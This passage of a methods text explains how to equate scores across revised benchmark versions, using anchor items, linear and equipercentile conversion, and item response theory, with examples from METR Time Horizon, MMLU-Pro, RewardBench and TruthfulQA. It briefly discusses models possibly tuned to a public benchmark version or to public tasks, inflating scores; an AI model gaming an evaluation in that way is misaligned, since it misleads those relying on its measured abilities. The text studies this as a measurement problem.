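The main advantage of testing the same people twice is precision. In the 1999 study, scores had a standard deviation of 17.19 and a correlation of .71 between versions. With those values, if 200 people took both versions, the standard error of the version effect (the typical size of its sampling error) would be about 0.9 points. If 100 people took A and another 100 took B, it would be about 2.4 points, and reducing it to 0.9 would take nearly 700 people per version. The single-group and counterbalanced designs also provide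 a correlation between the versions, which is evidence about whether they measure the same construct.

### Random groups

Random assignment avoids order effects because each person takes only one version. Large testing programs usually alternate the versions as they hand them out, which Moses notes makes the groups more alike than simple random sampling would. Random assignment needs a larger sample, however, and it can't show how scores on different versions correlate.

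This rules the design out for most expert baselines. With two groups of ten ethicists and a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the difference between the group means is about 4.5 points, more than half the size of an eight-point version effect.

When large samples are available, Moses recommends combining random groups with a separate anchor test that everyone takes at the end. The anchor corrects for chance differences between the groups. Because it comes last, it can't affect the main scores, and analysts can drop it if fatigue has made its results unreliable.

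### Different groups connected by shared items

Researchers often can't assign test-takers to versions at random, because one group took version A years ago and another is taking version B now. Items shared by both versions, called an anchor, can then show how the groups differ in ability. In an invented case, the first group averages 70 on A and 14 out of 20 on the anchor, and the second averages 66 on B and 15 on the anchor. The second group did better on the anchor, so the four-point gap between the raw averages probably understates how much harder B is. If the first group's scores have a standard deviation of 10 on A and 2 on the anchor, one anchor point is half a standard deviation, or five points on A. The second group would therefore probably have averaged about 75 on A, which makes B an estimated nine points harder.

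The 75 is estimated rather than observed. The estimate assumes that the anchor and version A have the same relationship in both groups, which these data can't test because the second group never took A.

Researchers can test the anchor method on other data. *Mixed-Format Tests* (Kolen and Lee, 2011) describes studies that divided a single Advanced Placement exam (an American exam for college credit) into two shorter forms with some items in common. Every student had answered both forms, so the researchers could link the forms directly and treat the result as correct. They then assembled groups of students with different average ability and checked how close the anchor method came to that result. The same test would be easy to run on an AI benchmark, where every model has usually answered every question.

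### Choosing the anchor items

An anchor should be a small copy of the whole test. Moses reports that the usual advice is to match the test's content and average difficulty and to include at least 20 items or 20% of the test. Coverage matters as much as length. One shared dilemma would make up 20% of DIT2, but its 12 items would all concern the same story. If that story were set in a hospital and one group included many nurses, the anchor would overstate that group's ability on the rest of the test.

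Moses cites research suggesting that an anchor doesn't need as wide a spread of difficulty as the full test. That advice comes from exams whose candidates are fairly similar from year to year, and AI systems differ much more. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) calibrates a set of anchor items on a reference panel of language models. It warns that a model outside the panel's range gets an unreliable ability estimate, because the set may contain too few items near the limit of what that model can do. So an anchor for AI systems should probably cover the whole range of difficulty, including some items harder than those needed to measure today's best models.

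Test takers also have to treat the anchor like the rest of the test. Anchor items placed within the two versions should appear at similar points in each. If the anchor is separate, test takers should not be able to recognize it, because they may not try as hard on questions that don't count.

Leaked items do more damage in an anchor than elsewhere. Suppose the two groups in the example were equally able, and the second group scored one point higher on the anchor only because it had seen some of the items. Version B would then be only four points harder, but the analyst would still estimate nine, and the converted score of everyone who took B would be five points too high. Unpublished items are safer. *MoReBench* describes a plan to release 500 scenarios and keep the rest as a private test set, which a future revision could use as its anchor.

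Anchor items must also keep the same meaning, not just the same wording. Outdated references, like DIT1's to the Vietnam War, can make an item harder or easier for one group than for another of equal ability, and the anchor method will wrongly count that change as a difference in ability.

### AI systems as the common test-takers

The anchor can also be a group of test-takers that take both versions, which is called a single-group design. This is much easier with AI models than with people, because a researcher can run a model on each version in a separate session, and if nothing carries over between sessions, there is no fatigue or practice effect. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* used between 3,467 and 4,680 models per benchmark as common test-takers, which is unusually many. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) describes tens of thousands of questions and only tens or hundreds of models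 as more typical.

For a link between two published versions, there may be fewer than ten. Costa linked METR's Time Horizon 1.0 to version 1.1 through seven systems, and MMLU to MMLU-Pro through six. Both are capability benchmarks, covering long tasks and general knowledge, and they appear here because Costa actually measured the links. The equation is

$$g(Y_{\text{new}}) = a + b\,g(Y_{\text{old}}) + \varepsilon$$

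where *g* is the scale on which the analyst expresses the scores, such as a logarithm. If the slope *b* is 1, the revision moved every system by the same amount on that scale. If it is larger than 1, the new version spreads the systems further apart.

The Time Horizon slope is 1.206 on a logarithmic scale (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). At that slope, if one system's old time horizon is twice another's, its new one is about 2.3 times the other's, and a tenfold difference becomes about sixteenfold. So the revision's effect depends on how capable the system is.

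METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes the changes to its tests in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests. It published both the old and new estimates for seven systems.

| System | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
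|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The older systems' estimates fell and the newer ones' rose, so progress looks faster on the new version. Among systems released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days according to version 1.0 and every 131 days according to version 1.1. METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The software seems to have mattered less. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, but three other systems showed no significant difference.

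A regression on the figures in the table gives a slope of about 1.26, slightly steeper than Costa's. Costa used later data, and a correction METR made in March 2026 may explain the difference. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a mistake in the fitting procedure tended to lower the estimates for weak systems and raise those for strong ones. Correcting it would reduce the slope, even though the systems' answers had not changed.

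A bigger problem is that the slope depends heavily on the two versions of GPT-4. Without them, the other five systems in the table give a slope of about 1.03, but with so few systems the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 1.5, so this doesn't show that the true slope is 1. Costa checked the result by leaving out one system at a time and got slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, but every one of those checks kept at least one version of GPT-4. METR also notes that it ran GPT-4 0314 on the new tasks with the old software because the model was about to be withdrawn, so that score doesn't strictly belong to either version of the benchmark.

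### The slope depends on the scale

Costa fitted the same six systems' MMLU and MMLU-Pro scores on four scales. The slope was 1.312 on raw percentages, 1.984 on their logarithms, 0.976 on the logit scale (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer), and 1.043 on the probit scale (a similar scale based on the normal curve).

In an invented example, one model scores 80% on the old test and 60% on the new one, and another scores 90% and 77%. In raw percentages, the gap between them grows from 10 points to 17, a slope of 1.7. On the logarithmic scale, the slope is about 2.1. On the logit scale, the slope is about 1, because that scale stretches differences near the ceiling and makes the step from 80% to 90% about as large as the step from 60% to 77%. The new test then appears harder by the same amount for both models.

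None of these descriptions is wrong. Logit and probit scales suit scores that cannot go above 100%, but, as Costa points out, that alone doesn't make either one right. An analyst who tries several scales and reports the one with a slope near 1 has not shown that the revision was a simple shift. It is better to choose the scale before looking at the results and to explain the choice.

### How many systems a link needs

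Both links include too few systems to detect moderate departures from a slope of 1. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. Costa calculates that each link reaches 80% power only if the slope differs from 1 by about 25%. To reach 80% power for a difference of 10%, the Time Horizon link would need about 31 systems and the MMLU link about 23.

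The logit slope of 0.976 for MMLU is weak evidence that the revision affected all systems equally, because its interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159. The new version might shrink the differences between systems by a fifth or widen them by a sixth.

The figures of 23 and 31 assume that additional systems would be as noisy as the present ones and equally spread out in ability. A wider spread would reduce the number needed, since doubling the spread halves the standard error of the slope, as would using four times as many systems. Ten systems chosen to cover the whole range of scores could be more useful than 30 recent ones with similar scores. Costa's regression also treats the old scores as exact, but random error in them tends to make the fitted slope too flat. This error is large for Time Horizon, where METR's original interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

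A larger Time Horizon link may already be possible. METR re-estimated 14 systems, including the seven in its table, and says it has put the data for both versions in a public repository.

### Why models can be poor anchors

Models from one developer are not independent test-takers, because they tend to share training data and methods and so may find the same version unusually easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale using only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores. Models with scores on more than one benchmark connected the benchmarks. The paper's formula predicted most scores fairly well, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on a benchmark that involves images, where Gemini models did better than predicted. Linking those two benchmarks through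 Claude models alone would therefore make the image benchmark look harder than linking them through Gemini models would.

Developers may also have trained or tuned their models on one version. RewardBench tests reward models, which score a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human preferences, and safety is among the areas it covers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that models scored about 20 points lower on version 2. Scores on the two versions also correlated less closely among other developers' models than among the researchers' own. The researchers take this as a possible sign that other developers had tuned their models to version 1. If so, those models' version 1 scores are too high, and using them to link the versions would exaggerate how much harder version 2 is.

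Unusually good results on public items do not prove that a model trained on them. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left them out, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from almost 12 hours to just over 7, while most systems' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. Anthropic, which makes the model, said it had not trained the model on these tasks. METR suspects the model is good at the kind of optimization problem that appears in several of them. Either way, if this model were used as an anchor to link versions, the link would depend on whether the public tasks were included.

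Some models also can't easily be retested on a new version. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 systems with version 1.0 scores, partly because some were no longer available and others, such as GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that runs them. The missing systems include the weakest, whose scores would have widened the range. Costa recommends testing a fixed panel of open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, on every version. METR's data could not provide such a panel because none of the 35 open-weight systems in Costa's sample had a time horizon.

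At the other end of the range, the strongest systems soon have few difficult tasks left. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes version 1.1 as nearly saturated within weeks of its release. A system that completes almost every task on both versions provides little evidence of how they differ.

Running the same model many times does not make up for a shortage of models. METR typically has each model attempt each task eight times, which averages out luck in individual attempts. But a version that happens to suit a model will suit it on all eight attempts. If this interaction between models and versions has a standard deviation of four points, then with seven models the standard error of the version effect cannot fall below about 1.5 points, however many times each model runs.

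Finally, two versions may get different ratings from people but similar ratings from a model. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios in ways that changed their meaning. In one scenario, a person always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. In the reworded version, the person always pays off debts before buying food for their children. The average human rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.70 to 3.81. A link based on that model would show almost no difference between two wordings that people judge very differently.

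### Revisions of moral and alignment benchmarks

No developer of a moral or alignment benchmark appears to have released a revision together with an anchor study and a score conversion. A few have taken a first step by testing the same models on the old and new versions.

Part of the 20-point drop in scores from RewardBench to RewardBench 2 comes from the format, since the new version offers four answers instead of two. A model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 90% with two options and 85% with four. Zhu and Lazar rescored MoReBench using the models' stored responses, which removes variation between runs and so isolates the change in criteria better than a fresh test would. But their comparison covers only 13 models and no people.

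The closest case is TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its multiple-choice version gives one true answer and four or five false ones, some of them paraphrases of each other, so a model might find the true answer by picking the odd one out. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) introduced a version with one true and one false answer and ran the same models on both. The scores correlated very highly, and nearly all the models did better on the new version. The paper concludes that models had not been exploiting the paraphrases much, because otherwise the extra options should have raised their scores on the old version. But guessing earns 50% on the new version and at most 20% on the old one, so a model could have exploited the paraphrases and still scored lower on the old version.

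The high correlation doesn't show that either version measures truthfulness. *Judging by the cover* reports that a simple classifier picks out the true answers on the new version with 68.9% accuracy using only six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and negation. If the old version has similar cues, models that respond to them would do well on both. There is also no human score for the new version, because people have answered TruthfulQA only in its original open-ended form. Evans and colleagues say that the best model is probably close to human level on that version, but they are estimating the human baseline.

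## Converting total scores from one version to another

Kolen explains that the traditional methods of converting scores match certain features of the two score distributions for a particular group of people. Mean conversion matches the averages, linear conversion matches the averages and standard deviations, and equipercentile conversion matches the whole distributions.

In the invented example, the group averaged 70 on version A (SD 10) and 62 on version B (SD 8). The experts scored 82 on A and the model scored 74 on B, so to compare them we need to convert the model's 74 to a score on A.

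### Mean and linear conversion

Mean conversion adds the difference between the group's two averages to every score:

$$x_A = x_B + (\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

The group's mean is eight points higher on A than on B, so mean conversion turns the model's 74 on B into 82 on A, level with the experts. This method assumes that B is harder by the same amount at every score, which is wrong if scores are more spread out on one version. If scores follow a normal curve, only about 2% of the group score above 78 on B. Mean conversion turns that 78 into 86, but about 5% of the group score above 86 on A.

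Linear conversion corrects for the spread as well. It gives each score the same distance from the average on both versions, measured in standard deviations:

$$x_A = \mu_A + \frac{\sigma_A}{\sigma_B}(x_B - \mu_B)$$

The model's 74 is 1.5 standard deviations above the average on B. That corresponds to 85 on A, three points above the experts. The adjustment grows with the score, from 5 points at 50 to 8 points at 62 and 11 points at 74. Rest and colleagues used this method to rescale the N2 index to the mean and standard deviation of the P index.

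Linear and mean conversion give the same converted scores if the standard deviations are equal. Linear conversion assumes that the two distributions have the same shape, so it is inaccurate if, for example, many people score close to the maximum on one version but not on the other.

### Equipercentile conversion

Equipercentile conversion makes no assumption about shape. It treats two scores as equivalent if the same percentage of the group falls below each of them:

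$$x_A = F_A^{-1}\big(F_B(x_B)\big)$$

F_B gives the proportion of the group below a given score on B, and the inverse of F_A gives the score on A with that proportion below it. Suppose 200 people took both versions and scored as follows. The averages and standard deviations are the same as before, to the nearest point.

| Score band (invented data) | People on B | Running total on B | People on A | Running total on A |
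|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 to 60 | 65 | 74 | 13 | 23 |
| 60 to 70 | 105 | 179 | 66 | 89 |
| 70 to 80 | 19 | 198 | 90 | 179 |
| 80 to 90 | 2 | 200 | 20 | 199 |
| 90 to 100 | 0 | 200 | 1 | 200 |

To convert a score of 74 on B to its equivalent on A, an analyst first estimates how many people scored below 74 on B. On that version, 179 people scored below 70 and another 19 scored between 70 and 80. If those 19 scores are evenly spaced, 7.6 of them are below 74, so 186.6 people, or 93.3% of the group, scored below 74. The equivalent score on A must also have 186.6 people below it. On A, 179 people scored below 80 and another 20 scored between 80 and 90, so the equivalent score has 7.6 of those 20 people below it. That point is 38% of the way from 80 to 90, at 83.8.

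The equipercentile score is lower than the 85 from linear conversion because scores on A have a longer tail at the bottom than at the top. The two methods differ more for low scores. For example, a 50 on B becomes 55 by linear conversion and 49 by equipercentile conversion.

But this flexibility makes each part of the conversion depend on the few people who scored nearby. Only 21 people scored above 80 on A. If four of the people just below 80 had scored just above it, the model's converted score would have been 84.8 instead of 83.8.

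Larger samples reduce this problem but do not remove it. Kolen converted scores between two forms of a 40-item ACT mathematics test using more than 3,000 students. A 20 on the second form matched about 17 on the first, and a 25 matched about 23. The conversion curve still had a bump near a score of 30, which Kolen attributes to sampling error.

Analysts therefore usually smooth the data. Moses describes two common methods. Log-linear presmoothing replaces each score distribution with a smoother one that keeps chosen features of the original, such as its mean, spread and skewness. Cubic spline postsmoothing smooths the conversion curve instead. Both reduce random error but introduce some bias, and Moses does not consider either clearly better. Because too much smoothing can distort the true relationship, Kolen advises trying more than one method or amount and checking the results on a graph.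 Lee, Lee and Brennan (2010), in *Assessing Equating Results Based on First-order and Second-order Equity*, tried five amounts of postsmoothing on school tests with 2,000 pupils per form. They chose one that gave a smooth curve while staying within one standard error of the unsmoothed results at most scores.

Another option, kernel smoothing, spreads each score into a small bell curve before matching percentiles. *Propensity Score Methods for Local Test Score Equating* (2024) notes that the result approaches linear conversion as the curves widen, so choosing between linear and equipercentile conversion is partly choosing how much to smooth.

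### Why regression gives a different answer

Regression also produces a score on A from a score on B, and its formula differs from linear conversion only by the correlation ρ between the versions:

$$\hat{x}_A = \mu_A + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_A}{\sigma_B}(x_B - \mu_B)$$

With a correlation of .7, the model's 74 becomes 80.5, which is below the expert average.

| Method | Model's 74 on B, expressed on A | Compared with the experts' 82 |
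|---|---|---|
| Mean conversion | 82 | level |
| Linear conversion | 85 | 3 points above |
| Equipercentile conversion (200 people in the table) | 83.8 | 1.8 points above |
| Regression | 80.5 | 1.5 points below |

Regression predicts scores rather than equating them, so it pulls the model's score toward the group's average. The pull gets stronger as the correlation falls, and at a correlation of zero the prediction is 70 for everyone.

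This makes regression unsuitable for comparing scores from different versions. If an analyst converted the whole group's B scores by regression, the converted scores would have a standard deviation of 7 instead of 10. Assuming normal distributions, about 12% of the group would score above 82 on A, but only about 4% would have a converted score above 82. Strong test-takers would therefore be better off taking A.

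Regression is also not reversible. Using it to predict a B score from 80.5 on A gives 67.9, not the original 74. In the invented example, the direction of conversion even changes who scores higher. The model trails the experts by 1.5 points if the analyst converts its score to A, but leads by 5.3 if the analyst converts the experts' 82 to B, which gives 68.7. Linear conversion puts the model ahead in both directions, by 3 points on A or 2.4 points on B.

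Another reason not to use regression here is that its pull toward 70 makes sense only for someone drawn from the group, and neither the model nor the experts were. Luck also largely averages out across the expert panel, so there is little reason to expect the experts' average to fall toward that of ordinary people on another version.

For predicting an individual's score, though, regression is better. Moses (2014), in *Quantifying Error and Uncertainty Reductions in Scaling Functions*, compares the typical prediction errors of the two methods:

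$$\text{regression: } \sigma_A\sqrt{1-\rho^2} \qquad\qquad \text{linear conversion: } \sigma_A\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

With a correlation of .7, the error is 7.1 points for regression and 7.7 points for linear conversion. Guessing the average for everyone would give an error of 10 points, so regression reduces the error by 29% and linear conversion by 23%. At a correlation of .5, linear conversion is no better than guessing the average, and below .5 it is worse. Above .8, the two methods are almost equally accurate.

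Some psychometricians would not publish a conversion between different tests unless using regression to predict one score from the other at least halved the uncertainty, which takes a correlation of about .87. The two versions of the Defining Issues Test correlated at .71, or .79 when both used the same index and checks. Both correlations are too low by this standard to convert one person's score with confidence. Converting a group's average is less demanding because individual errors partly cancel out.

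### The standard error of a converted score

Even a suitable method gives a somewhat different conversion with each sample of people. The standard error of equating is the typical size of this variation at a given score. For linear conversion, when the same *n* people take both versions and their scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, its square is

$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma_A^2(1-\rho)\left[2+(1+\rho)z^2\right]}{n}$$

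Here z is the number of standard deviations between the score and the average on B. The psychometrician Frederic Lord derived the formula in 1950, and Zeng (1991) derives it again in *Standard Errors of Linear Equating for the Single-Group Design*. The 2 in the brackets reflects uncertainty about the two averages, and the term with z² reflects uncertainty about the two standard deviations. The error is therefore smallest at the average and grows toward either end of the scale.

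The model's score of 74 has a z-score of 1.5. If 100 people took both versions and their scores correlate at .7, the model's converted score of 85 has a standard error of 1.3 points and a 95% interval from 82.4 to 87.6. With 30 people and the same correlation, the standard error is 2.4 points and the interval runs from 80.3 to 89.7. Even before allowing for uncertainty in the expert average, the analyst can just about rule out a tie with the experts with 100 people, but not with 30.

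The formula is less accurate when scores are skewed. Zeng tested it in simulations and on 500 candidates' answers to a professional licensing exam, which he split into two 75-item halves. Candidates got about 73% of the items right, and their scores had a long lower tail. With data like these, the formula underestimated the standard error at low scores and overestimated it at high ones. A more general formula that doesn't assume normality gave the same standard errors, to two decimal places, as the bootstrap, which repeats the conversion on many random resamples of the same people. The bootstrap takes more computing time, though that matters less now than in 1991, and it also works for equipercentile conversion.

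These figures do not include systematic error. If everyone took B second and was tired, a larger sample would make the estimated conversion more precise but would not remove the bias from fatigue.

### Small samples

Mean conversion estimates only the difference between two averages, so it needs fewer people than linear conversion. In the invented example, its standard error is 1.3 points with 30 people, about the same as linear conversion with 100. But if the true standard deviations are 10 and 8, mean conversion gives a model that scored 74 on B a converted score three points too low, regardless of sample size. Counting both this error and the standard error, mean conversion would be more accurate than linear conversion at that score only with 13 or fewer people.

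If the true standard deviations were closer, such as 10 and 9.5, mean conversion would be off by only 0.6 points at a score of 74, and it would be the more accurate method with up to about 210 people. A small sample can't show which case applies. If 30 people's scores have standard deviations of 10 and 8 on the two versions, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 0.97 to 1.61, so the true spreads could be equal.

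An analyst can go further and shrink the conversion toward no change, which means adding only part of the estimated difference. The weight on the estimate that minimizes the expected squared error is

$$w = \frac{d^2}{d^2+s^2}$$

where d is the true difference between the averages and s is the standard error of its estimate. With 30 people and a true difference of eight points, the best weight is .97, so shrinking achieves almost nothing. With a true difference of one point it is .37, and adding only about a third of the estimated difference would be better than adding all of it.

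Nobody knows d in advance. NCME's *Recent Scaling, Linking, & Equating Related Publications 2010–2022* (2022), a bibliography from the National Council on Measurement in Education, summarizes two studies that show the risk. Kim, von Davier and Haberman averaged a standard conversion with one that leaves scores unchanged, using samples of 19 to 70 people from a licensing program. This did worse than ordinary linear methods because the forms differed markedly in difficulty. Kim, Livingston and Lewis combined the new data with conversions between earlier forms of the same test. When 50 or fewer people took the new form, this improved accuracy for a form about as hard as its predecessor but reduced it for a much harder one. Shrinking would have been a poor choice for MoReBench, where new scoring criteria raised the average by 18.4 points.

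The circle-arc method avoids some of these problems. In *Small-Sample Equating by the Circle-Arc Method*, Livingston and Kim (2008) fix the two ends of the conversion curve in advance and use the data only to estimate one point in the middle. Like mean conversion, this method requires little estimation, but it lets the adjustment shrink toward the ends of the scale. If 0 on B corresponds to 0 on A, 100 to 100, and 62 to 70, a circle through these three points converts the model's 74 to 80.3, which would put the model below the experts. However, the curve also implies that scores near the average are less spread out on A than on B, and in the example they are more spread out. With 100 people, that mismatch would be a good reason to reject the curve.

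Circle-arc conversion has done well on real exams. *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Equating With Randomly Equivalent Groups* used six pairs of test forms, each built from an exam with at least 9,000 takers, and treated the equipercentile conversion in the full group as correct. It then drew 1,000 pairs of samples, with 50 to 400 people in each sample. At every sample size, circle-arc conversion came closer to the full-group result than mean, linear or smoothed equipercentile conversion, or no conversion.

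Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, compared 69 methods on 1,000 real exams. They split each exam into two forms with some shared items and gave the forms to groups of 50 to 2,000 candidates. The groups were sometimes equal in ability and sometimes not. With 100 or fewer candidates per form, a simple item response model and a new method called odds-transform equating gave the best results. Circle-arc also did surprisingly well, even in larger samples. Unsmoothed equipercentile conversion and leaving scores unchanged both did consistently worse than some other method. Many of the remaining methods gave similar results, so the choice among them often matters little.

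There is less evidence from programs that really are small. *Equating at a Small Language Program* found the most error with no conversion and with mean conversion, and the least with a form of circle-arc. *Equating in small-scale language testing programs* (2017) could not identify a best method, but chose circle-arc for a trial because it reduced random error and was fairly easy to compute. Overall, the case for simple methods in small samples is good, but mean conversion is not the only simple method. Leaving scores unconverted is sensible only if there is reason to think the versions are almost equally hard.

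### When different groups took the versions

When only an anchor connects the two groups, there are two main ways to convert scores, and they can give different answers.

Chained conversion first converts B scores to anchor scores, using data from the group that took B, and then converts anchor scores to A scores, using data from the group that took A. Each step can be linear or equipercentile. The method assumes that each conversion would be the same in the other group.

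The alternative is to project both versions onto a common population, which can be either group or a mixture of the two. To estimate how the B group would have done on A, the analyst takes the A scores of people in the A group at each anchor score and reweights them to match the B group's anchor scores:

$$P_{\text{B group}}(A=a) = \sum_v P_{\text{A group}}(A=a \mid V=v)\;P_{\text{B group}}(V=v)$$

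Here V is the anchor score. The analyst now has an estimated score distribution on A and an observed score distribution on B for the same population, and can match them by linear or equipercentile conversion. The method assumes that people with the same anchor score would do equally well on A regardless of their group.

In the earlier anchor example, the B group averaged 66 on B and scored one anchor point higher than the A group, which averaged 70 on A. With linear chaining, one anchor point is worth five points on A, so the 66 converts to 75. Projection uses regression, so if the anchor and A correlate at .8, one anchor point is worth four points on A. The B group's estimated average on A is then 74, so version B looks eight points harder instead of nine. If the groups had differed by three anchor points, the two methods would have disagreed by three points.

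Projection and chained conversion agree if the groups have the same anchor scores or if the anchor correlates perfectly with both versions. According to Moses, projection generally has smaller standard errors and is more accurate when the groups are similar. Chained conversion is less biased and more accurate when the groups differ more. Projection has trouble with very different groups because an unreliable anchor makes them look more alike than they are. Levine's method is meant to correct for this by using estimates of error-free scores. It can work well with large group differences if its assumptions hold.

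The choice of anchor items adds an error that the usual standard errors leave out. In a study listed in the NCME bibliography, Michaelides found that, on a statewide exam, this error was small compared with the other errors in an individual student's score. But it does not shrink as more people take the test, so it may become the largest source of error in a group average, which is how most expert baselines are expressed.

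Chains can also connect a series of revisions, from version 3 to version 2 and then to version 1, but errors build up with each link. If each link had an independent standard error of 1.3 points, a chain of three links would have a standard error of about 2.3. Testing programs can guard against this by linking a new form directly to several old ones. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT program linked each new form to four earlier forms, which made it easier to notice when one link gave an odd result.

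### Floors, ceilings and scores outside the observed range

Conversions are least reliable at the ends of the scale, where few people score. *Sequential generalized kernel equating* (2026) includes a table that converts a score of 0 to −0.25, an impossible score. The standard error at 0 is 0.81, about twice the 0.41 at a score of 16.

Linear conversion has the same problem at the top of the scale. If both invented versions run from 0 to 100, it turns 90 on B into 105 on A, and every score above 86 on B converts to more than 100. Lee and colleagues replaced converted scores that fell outside the scale with the lowest or highest possible score. This keeps the results on the scale but hides differences, since models with 88 and 95 on B would both get 100 on A.

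Equipercentile conversion based on percentile ranks stays on the scale because it matches the highest score on one version to the highest on the other. It can still be inaccurate near the ends of the scale. In simulations with 500 test-takers, *A Comparison of IRT Observed Score Kernel Equating and Several Equating Methods* found very little bias with any method except equipercentile conversion, which was more biased at low and high scores, especially low ones.

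On multiple-choice tests, the effective floor is the score expected from guessing, and differences below it are mostly luck. *A Paradox in Digital Memory Assessment* converted scores between two versions of an online memory test, which people took in random order. The researchers first raised every score below chance to chance level, so that the conversion would start there. They also bootstrapped a standard error for each converted score, because percentiles are unstable at the extremes.

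No conversion can recover the information lost to a ceiling on B. If ten people get the maximum on B, they all receive the same converted score, even if their scores on A would have ranged from 85 to 98.

AI models may also score higher than anyone in the human sample. In the table of 200 people, nobody scored above 90 on B, so the data contain no equivalent for a model that scores 95. A linear conversion would extend the line to 111 and then cap the result at 100. With 100 people, the formula gives a standard error of about 3 points at that score, but this assumes that the line stays straight where there are no data. The data do show that the model scored higher on B than everyone in the group.

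## Linking versions item by item

A conversion of total scores depends on the group tested, and it is based on little data at scores that few people reached. Item response theory uses the answers to individual questions instead. If an analyst knows the difficulty of every item on both versions, measured on one scale, a test-taker's ability estimate should be the same on either version, apart from measurement error. Most of the work is putting the items on that scale.

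The simplest model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives the chance that test-taker *p* passes item *i* as

$$P_{pi} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_p-b_i)}}$$

where θ is ability and b is difficulty, both in units called logits. On a moral benchmark, "passing" means giving the answer that the key rewards. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance. With an ability 0.8 above the difficulty the chance is 69%, and with 1.1 it is 75%.

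The Rasch model assumes that all items separate strong test-takers from weak ones equally well. The two-parameter model (2PL) gives each item a discrimination, a, as well:

$$P_{pi} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_p-b_i)}}$$

If a is 2, someone 0.8 above the difficulty passes 83% of the time and someone 0.8 below passes 17% of the time. If a is 0.5, the figures are 60% and 40%, so passing the item is only weak evidence of who is better.

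The 2PL usually fits AI data better than the Rasch model. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted both models to eight safety benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch assumption of equal discrimination on all eight. The argument for Rasch is that its item difficulties should hold in any suitable group of test-takers, up to a constant. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* chose Rasch for that reason.

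### Why each fit has its own scale

Suppose an analyst multiplies every ability and difficulty by some number A, adds B, and divides every discrimination by A. Cook and Eignor (1991), in *IRT Equating Methods*, show that nothing observable changes:

$$\frac{a}{A}\Big[(A\theta+B)-(Ab+B)\Big] = a(\theta-b)$$

Every predicted probability is the same as before, so no amount of data can determine A or B. The software has to set an origin and a unit, often by giving the group that took the test a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a weaker group takes the new version, its average member also gets an ability of 0, and any item that both groups answered looks harder on the new scale. In the Rasch model the discrimination is fixed, so only the origin is arbitrary.

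Here is an invented example with three anchor items. The last two columns belong to a leak, discussed below.

| Anchor item | Old scale | New scale | Difference | New scale after a leak | Difference after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Average | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The anchors are on average 0.3 higher on the new scale, so the analyst subtracts 0.3 from every ability and difficulty on that scale. A model's ability of 1.1 on the new scale becomes 0.8 on the old one. Its chance of passing an old item of difficulty 0 is therefore .69. Without the shift, the analyst would have predicted .75.

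### Ways of joining the scales

With the 2PL, the unit may differ too. The mean/sigma method chooses A and B so that the anchor difficulties have the same mean and standard deviation on both scales. This is the same linear conversion, applied to difficulties instead of scores. In Cook and Eignor's example, the difficulties of 20 shared items have a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 1.06 in one fit, and 0.43 and 0.97 in the other. A is 1.06/0.97, or 1.09, and B is 0.29. With the same figures, a Rasch analyst would just add 0.33.

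Separate Rasch fits can also have different units if one version's items discriminate better as a set. In *Common-Item (or Common Person) Equating with Different Test Discriminations*, Burga León (2008) compares linking such scales to converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. He recommends the mean/sigma formula when the tests are known to work differently, but prefers to treat one form as correct and keep its unit when the two are supposed to be alike.

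Mean/sigma uses only the difficulties, which is a weakness because an item's difficulty and discrimination are estimated together, and two quite different pairs can give almost the same curve over the range of ability where there are data. Characteristic-curve methods compare the curves instead. The best-known one, by Stocking and Lord, adds up the anchor items' pass probabilities at each ability level to get an expected anchor score, then chooses the A and B that bring the two fits' expected scores closest together.

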